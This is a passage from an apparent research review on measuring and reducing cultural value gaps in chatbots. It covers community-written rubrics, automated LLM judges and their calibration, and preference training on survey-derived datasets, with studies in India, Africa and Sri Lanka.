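A reply can even score higher by overriding the user's values. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what the beliefs are. One of the four pruned criteria is that the chatbot should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. If the parents' religion teaches otherwise, a reply that simply affirms this would override their beliefs. Someone might defend that for the child's sake, but the reply would still be scored as closing a gap.

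### Other causes of a gap

Even where the chatbot's replies do settle questions, the women may object to them for reasons that have nothing to do with values.

| Cause | Example | How a study can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The reply gives the wrong enrolment date | Have an expert correct both replies before anyone judges them |
| Style | One reply is curt and the other is warm | Match the replies in tone and length |
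| Language quality | One reply is in stilted Hindi | Have a native speaker edit both |
| Noise | Raters hurry, or the chatbot's answer changes from one run to the next | Repeat the questions to the people and to the chatbot |
| Biased sample | Only students took part | Compare the sample with the users, and report results by group |

The most direct way to separate these causes is to ask people why they chose as they did. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons people gave in PRISM, including only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Agreement with a value appeared in 11.4% of the explanations, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factual accuracy and 17.4% for fluency. Explanations mentioned values in 5.7% of cases where the two replies expressed the most similar values,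 and in only 10.4% of cases where the values differed most.

This is strong evidence against reading every preference as a judgement about values, but it probably understates how much values matter. A woman who puts her family first may call a reply "helpful" because it takes her family into account, and a classifier would then label her reason as helpfulness. A better follow-up question would be what the reply got wrong about her situation.

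The same choice can also rest on different values. Yao and colleagues give the example of two people who agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The person from Singapore cared about accuracy, while the person from China cared about public order. Someone who recorded only their answers would miss this difference, and might wrongly expect them to agree about a true report that could cause panic. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues asked over 700 people in four Asian countries to rank the values relevant to a question and then write their own answer. An automated judge found that 95.3% of the answers fitted the stated values. But 84.5% still passed after the researchers swapped each person's top two values, so the judge was not a strict test of whether people followed their ranking.

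Another approach is to make the replies differ only in the value they express. Agarwal and colleagues generated all their training examples in English so that language quality would not vary. When people compared two models, the researchers told both models to stay under 100 words and randomised the order of the replies. The drawback of matching replies is that style can itself express a value. If a respectful way of speaking about parents is part of what the women want, an editor who gives both replies the same neutral tone removes some of the difference the study is meant to measure.

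The usual way of correcting for noise among raters can make a biased result worse, because many programs that clean survey data treat people who often disagree with the majority as careless. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates how reliable each person is while allowing different groups to have different answers. In its tests, standard methods became worse at recovering a minority's view the more the minority disagreed with the majority, while *NUTMEG* recovered both views. The model assumes that members of a group share one answer, so it may still treat a dissenter within a group as careless.

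The chatbot is a source of noise too. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models, with 30 different introductory instructions and with repeated runs of the same one. They then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations of model and question (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on a map of the world's cultures based on the survey, about as far apart as some countries are on that map.

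This makes it unwise to claim that a model is "closest to Sweden", but the gaps between models and people may still be real. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, which may be small because the models all lean the same way. With neutral instructions, every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in the half that favours self-expression over survival. If a researcher asks a chatbot about the training course in 30 wordings and gets "you are free to ignore them" in 28, that is good evidence that the chatbot tends to answer this way.

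The gap between a community's judgements and a model's outputs may be confined to one subject. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) tested the assumption that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others, and concluded that surveys of this kind have serious limitations. A small gap on festivals therefore doesn't justify skipping questions about family.

Finally, the gap may be due to the choice of participants rather than to culture. In the data from the four Asian countries, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was almost as large as the difference between cultures (0.306 compared with 0.354 on a values questionnaire). If most of the women who judge the chatbot are under 25, a gap that seems to reflect Indian culture may instead reflect their generation. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety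 Alignment* (2026) uses multilevel models to estimate the effects of culture and of characteristics such as age at the same time. These models work only if the sample includes people of different ages from each culture, so researchers have to plan for this when they recruit.

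## Community-written tests and the automated judges that apply them

When people say which of two replies they prefer, their answer applies only to those replies, so someone has to judge new replies each time the chatbot is revised. Researchers can instead turn people's judgements into a rubric, a list of criteria that applies to any output. Either a person or an automated judge (an AI model) can then use the rubric to score outputs.

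Johnson and colleagues, who held the workshops on AI-generated images of culturally important objects, take their method from the social sciences. Researchers start with a loose idea, such as respect for the family, and work with community members to define it precisely. They turn the definition into an instrument, such as a set of yes-or-no questions, which they apply to the system's outputs. Community members can therefore debate what respect means without knowing how the software will score it. In most evaluations, developers involve people only at the end, to rate finished outputs.

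Suppose women in the town agree that a respectful reply takes relatives' worries seriously and leaves the decision to the user. The rubric could ask whether the reply mentions the family's reasons, describes more than one course of action, and avoids saying whether the training course or the family's consent matters more. A definition that suits most of the women may still leave out what a few of them care about. The criteria may not cover the whole definition, and the scorer can misapply the criteria.

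### Samiksha: health questions in three Indian languages

The Indian health study by Hamna and colleagues used a process called Samiksha. Karya, CIP and Microsoft Research India ran it between June and August 2025, starting with interviews at the five CSOs. The researchers had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but the CSOs had little time, so the interviews became open conversations. The researchers used these conversations to identify eight health topics, such as pregnancy and the care of older relatives, plus a catch-all category. The CSOs sometimes disagreed about what makes a good reply. One wanted replies to offer slightly optimistic reassurance and direct the patient to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

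In the next phase, the 15 data workers wrote 810 health questions, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Many involve the family. In one, a woman who had a caesarean six years ago says everyone is telling her to have another child, and she hopes for a normal delivery this time. Another asks what to do when older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed at once but the hospital doctors prevent it.

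The researchers' sample questions had influenced some of what the workers wrote, and invented questions tend to be less urgent than the ones people ask when they are ill. To get real questions, the workers adapted 260 from chatbot logs into each language. Many made little sense outside the original conversation, and the researchers left them out of the evaluation.

In the last phase, three models answered the 810 questions. They were Sarvam-M, from a company in India, Qwen3-235B, from one in China, and Llama-3.1-405B, from one in the United States. Hamna and colleagues wrote no official answers to mark the replies against, because medical experts' time is expensive and official answers could have brought back the institutional bias the project was trying to avoid. Instead, the study's 23 raters scored the replies for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and compared them in pairs.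 GPT-4o and Sarvam-M did the same tasks as automated judges.

The automated judges gave almost every reply close to full marks. People's ratings were lower and varied much more, because people marked replies down for missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the judges overlooked. The researchers measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation. Each judge's correlation with people was about 0.13, while the judges' correlation with each other was about 0.40. Agreement with people was weakest on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M.

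A correlation of 0.13 means that a judge's scores account for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores (0.13 squared is about 0.017). This may understate what the judges can detect, because the scores of a judge that gives everything full marks vary too little to track people's scores, and disagreement among people also limits the correlation.

People and judges also differed in the pairwise comparisons, which avoid the problem of full marks. All of them ranked Llama last, but people ranked Qwen3 first and GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first, so a developer who relied on GPT-4o would not have chosen the model people liked best. Sarvam-M ranked Qwen3 first when it was the judge, so it did not simply favour its own replies.

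The rubric also left out the CSOs' request for replies that take account of the user's family and social setting. The researchers condensed the CSOs' advice into the four criteria because they were testing single replies rather than whole conversations. As a result, no criterion specifically covered the advice most relevant to overriding users' cultural values, although raters could still apply it when they compared replies.

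*UPDESH* (2025), a project that creates training data for Indian languages, repeated the collection process on a larger scale. It collected 4,399 questions in 11 languages about health, education, finance and law, which the researchers used for 91,982 pairwise comparisons between versions of their models. The legal questions include family and marriage matters, where values probably play a larger part than in most health questions. The process can produce thousands of questions, but having more questions does not fix a rubric that leaves values out.

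### Rubrics for pictures of cultural objects

Johnson and colleagues had community members help write the criteria. They chose six objects: a guide cane and a braille notetaker for blind and partially sighted people in Britain, a saree and a racing boat for Kerala, and a board game and a drum for Tamil Nadu. Workshop participants looked at 10 to 16 pictures of each object, said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and then listed what a good picture must show.

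Participants disagreed about a third of the pictures. For each object, the researchers kept five to ten criteria that people agreed were essential and dropped the contested ones. A picture passes only if it meets all the remaining criteria. A guide cane, for example, must be a long, straight stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it must not look like a wooden walking stick. Participants explained that walking sticks are mostly used by sighted people, so a picture that confuses the two hides something distinctive about blind people's lives.

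When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, the verdict matched that of most participants for over 80% of the pictures. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak test, because they had written the rubrics from the participants' judgements of those same pictures. A fair test would need new pictures and new judgements.

The researchers then collected 50 new pictures of each object from five image generators. A member of the team applied each rubric by hand, and GPT-4o applied it as an automated judge. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the agreement that a judge would reach by rejecting every picture.

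| Object | Pictures the researcher accepted | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement rates ranged from 78% to 88%, but it did better than rejecting every picture only for the guide cane. Most of the pictures were bad, so a judge could score well just by being strict. Separate results for good and bad pictures are more informative. For the drum, GPT-4o accepted 76% of the good pictures and rejected 85% of the bad ones, which could be useful for a first sort. For the board game, it accepted only 22% of the good pictures, so a developer who used it to choose training pictures would throw away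 most of the acceptable ones.

The judge's accuracy also varied between criteria. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid characters and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the criteria it handled badly were very important to community members. These errors look like failures of visual perception, which may be less common in models released since GPT-4o came out in 2024.

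GPT-4o can also write a rubric, but the quality varied by object. Its criteria for the saree largely matched the community's, but for the drum it left out the black disc on the drumhead, which produces the instrument's characteristic tone. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people a machine-written rubric first and holding full workshops only if they find serious faults. This would save time, though people who start from the machine's list may not think of what it lacks.

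### Stories for five African communities

A model can make more mistakes in a story than in a picture of a single object. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 199 AI-written stories about everyday life with diabetes, each told in four short paragraphs with pictures. The stories were set among the Hausa of Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community of Mozambique. Nineteen people from these communities practised on 20 stories, then each scored about 40 from 0 to 100 for how well the story fitted their community. They also marked the words and parts of pictures that influenced them, and explained their reasons in 15 group discussions.

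Some faults were factual. Stories about three communities outside Zimbabwe included sadza, a Zimbabwean food, and one story for the AmaXhosa treated umxhentso, a traditional dance, as a food. Other faults broke a norm. For example, a Xichangana participant considered it disrespectful that a picture showed a hospital patient wearing a hat. Participants also disliked stories that placed one correct local name in a generic plot, although a test that counted local names and foods would have given those stories credit.

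Five automated judges scored the same stories on the same scale, and the table gives the range of their results. Agreement between people is measured with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gives each story the same score.

| Community | People's average score | Agreement between people | Judges' correlation with people | Judges' average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 65.6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
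| Hausa | 57.4 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

The automated judges ranked the Luo and Hausa stories in much the same order as people did, and their average scores were close to people's. This is strong evidence that automated judges can sometimes follow a community's judgements.

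None of the AmaXhosa correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 25 combinations of judge and community. With 40 stories, a correlation had to reach about 0.47 to remain significant, so the study leaves open whether the judges work moderately well for this community. Only two people scored the AmaXhosa stories, compared with six for the Luo, so their average is noisier. But a standard formula shows that a perfect judge would still have reached a correlation of about 0.88 with that average, so noise explains only a small part of the low figures.

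The judges' scores for the Xichangana stories, the only ones in Portuguese, were 36 to 45 points too high. Participants objected that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. The judges may have rewarded fluent language without detecting that it was the wrong country's Portuguese. Ochieng and colleagues had deliberately given the judges no examples of the community's own judgements.

The researchers also ran a judge three times to see whether it would mark the same passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its runs averaged 0.78, compared with 0.42 between two people from the same community. The comparison favours the judge because it measures how well one model agrees with itself but how well different people agree with each other. A consistent judge may also make the same mistake every time, such as scoring every Xichangana story about 40 points too high.

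### What knowledge questions and checklists miss

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking a model questions about a culture, which is cheaper than having people read the stories it writes, would give the same information. The researchers asked 108 people from 71 regions of India to mark misrepresentations in 540 stories by six models, and 88% of the stories contained at least one. They then turned the marked passages into questions. For example, if a story described khakhra, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, as a freshly cooked breakfast, a question could ask how people usually eat it.

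On average, the models answered 76.9% of these questions correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they could often give the fact that would have prevented the error. The 88% figure may overstate the problem, because a story contains many details and one mistake was enough for it to count. Still, the results support Oh and colleagues' criticism of tests that treat culture as trivia.

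A rubric applied to the stories themselves avoids this problem, but it can contain only what people can put into words. In the workshops for *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), some participants found pictures "kind of off" but could not say why. The researchers had planned to build a standard test of cultural sensitivity for image generators, but gave up the idea after participants, especially experts in cultural studies, warned against a universal test.

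Kiden and colleagues replaced the test with a procedure that includes evaluators' emotional reactions. Evaluators first describe their own background and write down what they expect to see. They then rate a set of pictures, including how each one makes them feel, and discuss the results with others from the same culture. People from eight countries tried this on 312 pictures. Satisfaction and emotional reactions were not closely related to ratings of how accurate or stereotyped a picture was, so a checklist of visible features would have missed them.

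The same fault also mattered more to some groups than to others. Swiss evaluators found every picture of their country stereotyped, which would be the worst possible result on a test that only counted stereotypes. But they found none of the pictures demeaning, because they matched an idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists. Ugandan evaluators called 60% of the pictures of their country demeaning, partly because even those of the capital, Kampala, showed rural poverty.

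Agreement was higher in groups of similar people, such as the Irish and Pakistani groups, whose members were all women of similar ages. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture demeaning, but two men did not. The groups had only three or four members, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds more widely, a developer could make a test look more reliable by recruiting similar people, but would then learn less about who objects.

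### The case for and against automation

Human judges are affordable for a small study. The three models in Samiksha gave 2,430 replies, and at 20 rupees per rating, having one worker rate each reply would cost 48,600 rupees, or less than £500. Training and coordination would add to this, but a large developer could easily pay for it. Cost becomes a problem when a test covers many models. With 100 models and 10,000 questions, rating each reply once would cost 20 million rupees, and somebody would have to manage a million ratings. Hamna and colleagues consider purely human evaluation impractical at that scale.

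The other advantage of automation is repeatability. To know whether a revision reduced the gap, a developer needs to measure it the same way before and after. Human raters may be tired or stricter the second time, or may have been replaced by new people. An automated judge gives similar scores each time, as long as the developer keeps using the same version.

The main objection is that an automated judge can reintroduce the values the check is supposed to test. The judge is trained on much the same kinds of text and preference data as the chatbot it scores. If that data favors independence over family, the chatbot will tell the woman she is free to ignore her family, and the judge will rate the reply as helpful. The check will then find only a small gap, because both models share a value the woman does not.

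The Samiksha results fit this objection. The judges agreed with each other more than with people, and they agreed with people least about helpfulness, the criterion that depends most on what a person wants. But the results would look similar if the judges were just too lenient. The strong correlations for the Luo and Hausa stories count against the general objection, although a judge could detect wrong foods or clothes without reflecting any of a community's values.

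A better test would use pairs of replies that differ only in the value they express. If a judge chose the reply that favours independence much more often than the women did, that would be direct evidence that its own values affect its scores. None of these studies included such a test.

Specific criteria give the judge less room to apply its own values. Checking whether a reply asks why the family objects takes much less interpretation than checking whether it is helpful, which requires the judge to decide what counts as help. But a reply can satisfy a narrow criterion and still override the user's values, for example by asking about the family's reasons and then telling the user to ignore them.

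Hamna and colleagues suggest that automated judges sort large numbers of replies and people check the most important or risky ones. A developer who lets the judge choose what people see may still miss overrides, because a judge that rates "you are free to ignore them" highly will not send it for review. People should also check a random sample of the replies that the judge rated highly.

### What calibration can repair

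Calibration means comparing an automated judge's scores with community members' scores on a sample of outputs, then using the differences to correct the judge's other scores. A constant error is the easiest to correct. If a judge scores Xichangana stories 40 points too high on average, subtracting 40 points from each score gives the right average.

Subtraction does not improve the order in which the judge puts the stories. People's scores for the Xichangana stories had a standard deviation, or typical distance from their average, of only 4.5 points. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.5 with them. After the best possible straight-line correction, its typical error is

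4.5 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 3.9 points.

A developer who gave every story the community's average score of 24.5, without reading any of them, would have a typical error of 4.5 points. Nearly all the benefit of calibration here comes from learning that average, and the judge adds very little.

Where a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer can correct the total by using a formula that epidemiologists apply to imperfect medical tests:

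true pass rate = (*J* − *F*) ÷ (*T* − *F*),

where *J* is the share of all pictures that the judge accepts, *T* is the share of good pictures that it accepts, and *F* is the share of bad pictures that it accepts. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the judge accepted 21% of the drum pictures, including 76% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. The formula gives (21 − 15) ÷ (76 − 15), or about 10%, which matches the researcher's figure. It has to match here, because the error rates came from the same pictures, but a developer could apply the same rates to a new batch of similar pictures.

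The correction becomes unreliable when the judge can hardly tell good pictures from bad. For the board game, the judge accepted 22% of the good pictures, 10% of the bad ones, and 12% overall, from which the formula estimates a true pass rate of about 17%. If the judge accepted 15% of the next batch, a difference of one or two pictures in 50, the estimate would rise to 42%.

Correcting an automated judge's total, even accurately, doesn't show which of its verdicts are wrong. This matters little to someone comparing two image generators, but a lot to a user whose reply the judge wrongly passed. Calibration also can't add a missing criterion. If community members score only clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, even a judge that matches their scores perfectly won't separately score whether a reply overrides the user's cultural values.

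A judge calibrated to a community's average will also copy the majority's view. In the Nigerian group, it would learn to pass the picture that only the woman found demeaning. The developer could calibrate it separately for different groups, but would need enough judgements from each and would still miss disagreements within a group.

Ochieng and colleagues propose checking automated judges against each community's judgements to find out where the judges are reliable, and adding examples of those judgements to the judges' instructions. They did not test whether adding examples helps. The strong results for the Luo were not repeated for the Kikuyu, another community in the same country, so developers would need to repeat the check for each community, which reduces the savings from automation. They would also need to repeat it when the subject changes or a new model makes different kinds of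 mistakes.

### Which of these tests measure values

Most of these tests measure something other than whether an output respects people's values.

| Study | What a good score mainly indicates | How values enter |
|---|---|---|
| Hamna and colleagues, ratings | The reply is clear, useful and complete, and seems accurate | Only if raters treat a clash of values as unhelpful |
| Hamna and colleagues, comparisons | People prefer the reply | Mixed with language, length and accuracy |
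| Johnson and colleagues | The picture shows a usable, recognisable object | Through choices about how people want others to see them |
| Ochieng and colleagues | The story fits life in the community | Through norms of respect, dress and family life |
| Bhagat and colleagues | Readers find no misrepresentation | Mainly when a scene breaks a local norm |
| Kiden and colleagues | The picture is believable and not demeaning | Through judgements of what is demeaning |

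A test that looks purely visual can also involve values, as the braille notetaker shows. These devices can have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so a picture of either is accurate. Blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it draws attention to reading and writing by touch and supports their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology. Factual knowledge about the device would not be enough for a model to make this choice for them.

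The story scores cover values, but participants judged whether a story was typical of their community. A developer who wants to prevent a system from overriding users' values needs to ask whether participants endorse the values in a story.

The comparisons in Samiksha come closest to what researchers need for this check, because raters chose the reply they themselves thought better and recorded their reasons. Researchers could search the recordings for objections about family or respect and turn the common ones into criteria.

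A rubric for overriding would also need to account for the user's own values, because the same reply can override one woman's values and suit her neighbour. Researchers could write three versions of the question about the training course. In the first, the woman says she wants her family's consent; in the second, she has already decided to go; and in the third, she says nothing about it. A reply to either of the first two would fail if it decided against the value she had expressed and showed her no alternative. A reply to the third would pass only if it left the decision open. An automated judge might apply these criteria fairly well, since they concern what the reply does rather than whether it is good. A developer would still have to compare its verdicts with those of women in the town.

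## Revising the training data

Premise 4 is that closing the gap reduces overriding without unacceptable drawbacks. One way to close it is to train the chatbot on people's judgements. A developer who has asked women in the town to compare pairs of replies already has suitable data, because each comparison includes a prompt, the reply a woman preferred and the reply she rejected.

### How a comparison changes a model

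Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used way to train on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed adjusting the model directly, as a simpler alternative to fitting a separate score first.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model in training gives reply *y* to the prompt, and π₀(*y*) the probability that the frozen copy gives it. For a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l*,

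loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] ),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before and β again sets how firmly the method holds the model to its starting point. Each ratio measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons, which means making preferred replies gain on rejected ones.

Suppose reply A tells a woman to ignore her family, reply B asks why they object, and she prefers B. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes B ten times as likely and A a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. Comparisons the model still gets wrong influence each training step more than those it already gets right.

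If 100 women judge this pair and 20 choose A, the loss is lowest at the same lopsided ratio of B to A as with the score-based method described earlier. If only one woman judges it and chooses B, her comparison would keep pushing the model towards B, limited only by the other examples and the end of training.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't assert it half the time. Preference training is meant to select good behaviour from everything a model could do. This is sensible for questions of fact, but on questions of value it can remove a minority's answer.

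### Judged replies and survey answers

The Community Alignment dataset by Zhang and colleagues records which AI replies people chose after reading them. Agarwal and colleagues instead generated PLURAL from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries.

Only Community Alignment is participatory, because its participants judged an AI system's responses, while the survey respondents never saw any. For example, a man might have told an interviewer that children should be obedient, and years later a language model might be used to predict what advice he would like, with no opportunity for him to correct the prediction.

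Survey data have wider reach. Most of the national samples contain at least 1,200 people, and the samples can include people who have never used a chatbot. Community Alignment covers five countries. PRISM covers 75, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it includes only nine people from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

### PLURAL: from survey answers to national models

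For the released dataset, Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people should live. For each person and group, a language model received the person's background and answers and wrote five examples. Each example contained a realistic request for advice, a reply in line with the person's answers, and a reply that went against them. A second prompt expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot advice. The paper reports about 500,000 examples, although five examples for each of 41 groups and 2,000 people would total 410,000.

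In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply tells the worker not to join and to report the danger through official channels. The reply is deliberately one-sided, because the prompt told the model to "take sides" and not to sound neutral. One-sided replies make the value easier to learn, but they also train a chatbot to make decisions for its users. A chatbot that used to tell the woman with the training course to ignore her family might now tell her to obey them. Its answers would be closer to the national average, but it could still override as many women's values as before.

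The conversion preserved most of the differences between countries. A program could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated examples, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers read 50 examples and found that 98% reflected the respondent's answers, though with occasional mistakes, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario.

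They then used DPO to train separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each version on GLOBE, the independent study of nine cultural dimensions. The average error fell most for India, from 1.30 to 0.94 points on a seven-point scale, and least for Japan. The 27.7% reduction for India is relative to the model before this training, although the abstract describes it as relative to "strong baselines".

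Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be chance. For India, training on 5,000 PLURAL examples reduced it by 18.1%, while training on the same number of examples based on invented Indian characters reduced it by 7%. Real people's answers therefore supplied information that a model's generalizations about Indians lacked. The benefit varied by model, and two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, improved by only 6% to 7% for Brazil.

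### What the 176 evaluators judged

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people through Prolific for a blind comparison. Of these, 104 compared the PLURAL models with the original model, and 72 compared them with models trained on Community Alignment. The table gives the estimated probability that an evaluator chose the PLURAL model's reply.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
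|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

The two results for Brazil and the overall 57% could be due to chance. The others are statistically significant, but the evaluators were asked which reply was "more typical" of values in their country, so the results do not show whether people endorse the advice. The question also put Community Alignment at a disadvantage, because contributors to that dataset had chosen replies they liked, whether or not their compatriots would agree.

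The researchers asked evaluators which reply better matched their own values, but left the answers out of the paper because the sample was too small to estimate a country's values. That is a good reason not to publish national figures, but comparing each person's two answers would still have shown how often the typical reply conflicted with an evaluator's own values. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society as a whole prizes harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A chatbot that answered this person according to the typical Japanese view would override their values.

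The choice of prompts also limits the result. Evaluators saw prompts from a set of 36, which the researchers picked from 900 because the two models' automated scores differed most on them. This made differences in values easier to see. But if the models' replies to the other 864 prompts were indistinguishable, the PLURAL models' overall win rate against the original would be below 51%. The true figure is probably between that and 66%.

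The evaluators were also unlike many of the people a national chatbot would serve. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

### A Sri Lankan dataset that helped one model family

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built training data for one country, Sri Lanka. They surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil or English, and kept the 40 of 51 values that more than half of respondents endorsed. A language model then turned Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the values. Software translated them into Sinhala.

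The researchers trained three models on 120,000 of these examples, mixed with 50,000 general examples in Sinhala. They used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than DPO. They then tested the models on 1,000 pairs of statements. For each pair, the model decided whether one, both or neither was justifiable.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy in Sinhala before and after | Unusable answers before and after |
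|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights trained | 61.0% → 86.3% | 49.1% → 80.1% | 18.2% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small add-on trained | 64.5% → 73.6% | 56.3% → 73.5% | 13.8% → 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, small add-on trained | 73.4% → 56.9% | 65.5% → 40.8% | 0.1% → 0.1% |

Part of the Qwen models' improvement came from following the required answer format, which has nothing to do with values. Before training, their answers often didn't fit that format. If these were counted as wrong, the larger model was right on about 75% of its usable answers both before and after training, so its whole gain came from following the format. The smaller model improved on usable answers, from about 75% to 86%, but the general Sinhala examples may account for some of that gain, since the paper reports no version trained without them.

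Cohere's Aya-Expanse did worse on the test after training, even though it became the best of the trained models at writing explanations in English. Muthugala and colleagues suspect that the training settings didn't suit it, and that learning to explain a value doesn't teach a model to choose between statements. Another developer could therefore make a chatbot worse by training it on the same data.

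The best result, 95.3%, came from Gemma-4-31B, a larger Google model with no Sri Lankan training. This suggests that a newer model may sometimes help more than local data, at least on this test. But many of the 40 values, such as determination and health, are popular almost everywhere, so the test is less informative about the value conflicts in which a chatbot is likely to override someone.

The selection rule also excludes a value that 49% of respondents endorse, so the training data has no example of a reply that supports it. Tamil speakers helped choose the values, but the training data and the test contain no Tamil.

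### One model for each community, or one for all

If values differ between communities, a developer might train a separate model for each. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, ranging from a forum for historians to one for players of an old video game. The models had to distinguish comments in the top 5% by votes from those in the bottom 70%.

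The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Type of model | One pooled model | Separate models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical method | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| BERT, a small language model | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a newer version | 0.73 | 0.74 |

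Separate models did better than pooled ones each time, although each was trained on only a fifteenth of the data. For the two language models, the advantage was one point, which may not justify maintaining 15 models. A developer with a strong pooled model could reasonably keep it.

Training on the communities' votes mattered more than using separate models. Without such training, GPT-4o scored at most 0.62, even when given the community's description and the comment being answered. With simple instructions, the general-purpose models rejected over 80% of the comments that communities valued. They tended to penalise short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand.

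The evidence applies only loosely to advice about families. The votes date from 2016 and 2017, and a comment's score depends partly on when it appeared and who had already voted. Nobody asked the voters what they valued, so their votes aren't the kind of participation the check involves. People also choose which Reddit communities to join, whereas the woman with the training course didn't choose her town.

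### How training can flatten disagreement

The main objection to cultural fine-tuning is that a model can match a population better while losing the differences among its members. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested this with six models from 2023 to 2025 and survey data from 14 countries. They asked each model to answer as a person of a given country, age, sex, class and education. They scored alignment by how close the model's answers were to the real person's, and diversity by how much its answers differed between people from different countries.

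Fine-tuning on survey answers raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The models' diversity scores fell from 17.5–31.2 to 0.5–10.6, compared with 37.9 for real people. People's answers covered 3.6 options per question on average, while the fine-tuned models' answers covered 1.1 to 1.7.

Some models even converged on a minority view. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents said they trusted them somewhat, but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave the answer "Do not trust very much" every time.

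Zhang, Xu and Zhang used only supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found a similar pattern with DPO and a 70-billion-parameter model, about eight times as large as theirs. Training on survey answers from 12 countries raised the model's accuracy on new questions from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of that among real people. The model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread for five Western countries but only 11% for Nigeria. Sampling its words more randomly hardly helped.

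Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model makes a single best guess about each person. If 60% of people with the same description say yes, the most accurate guess is "yes" for all of them. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser with the same short descriptions would keep only about 31% of the human spread. The model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it lost differences that could have been predicted from the descriptions.

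Much of the diversity was also lost before anyone trained the model on cultural data. The spread fell from 122% of the human figure in the original text-prediction model to 59% after the first stage of ordinary chatbot training, so a developer can't keep the original diversity just by avoiding cultural fine-tuning.

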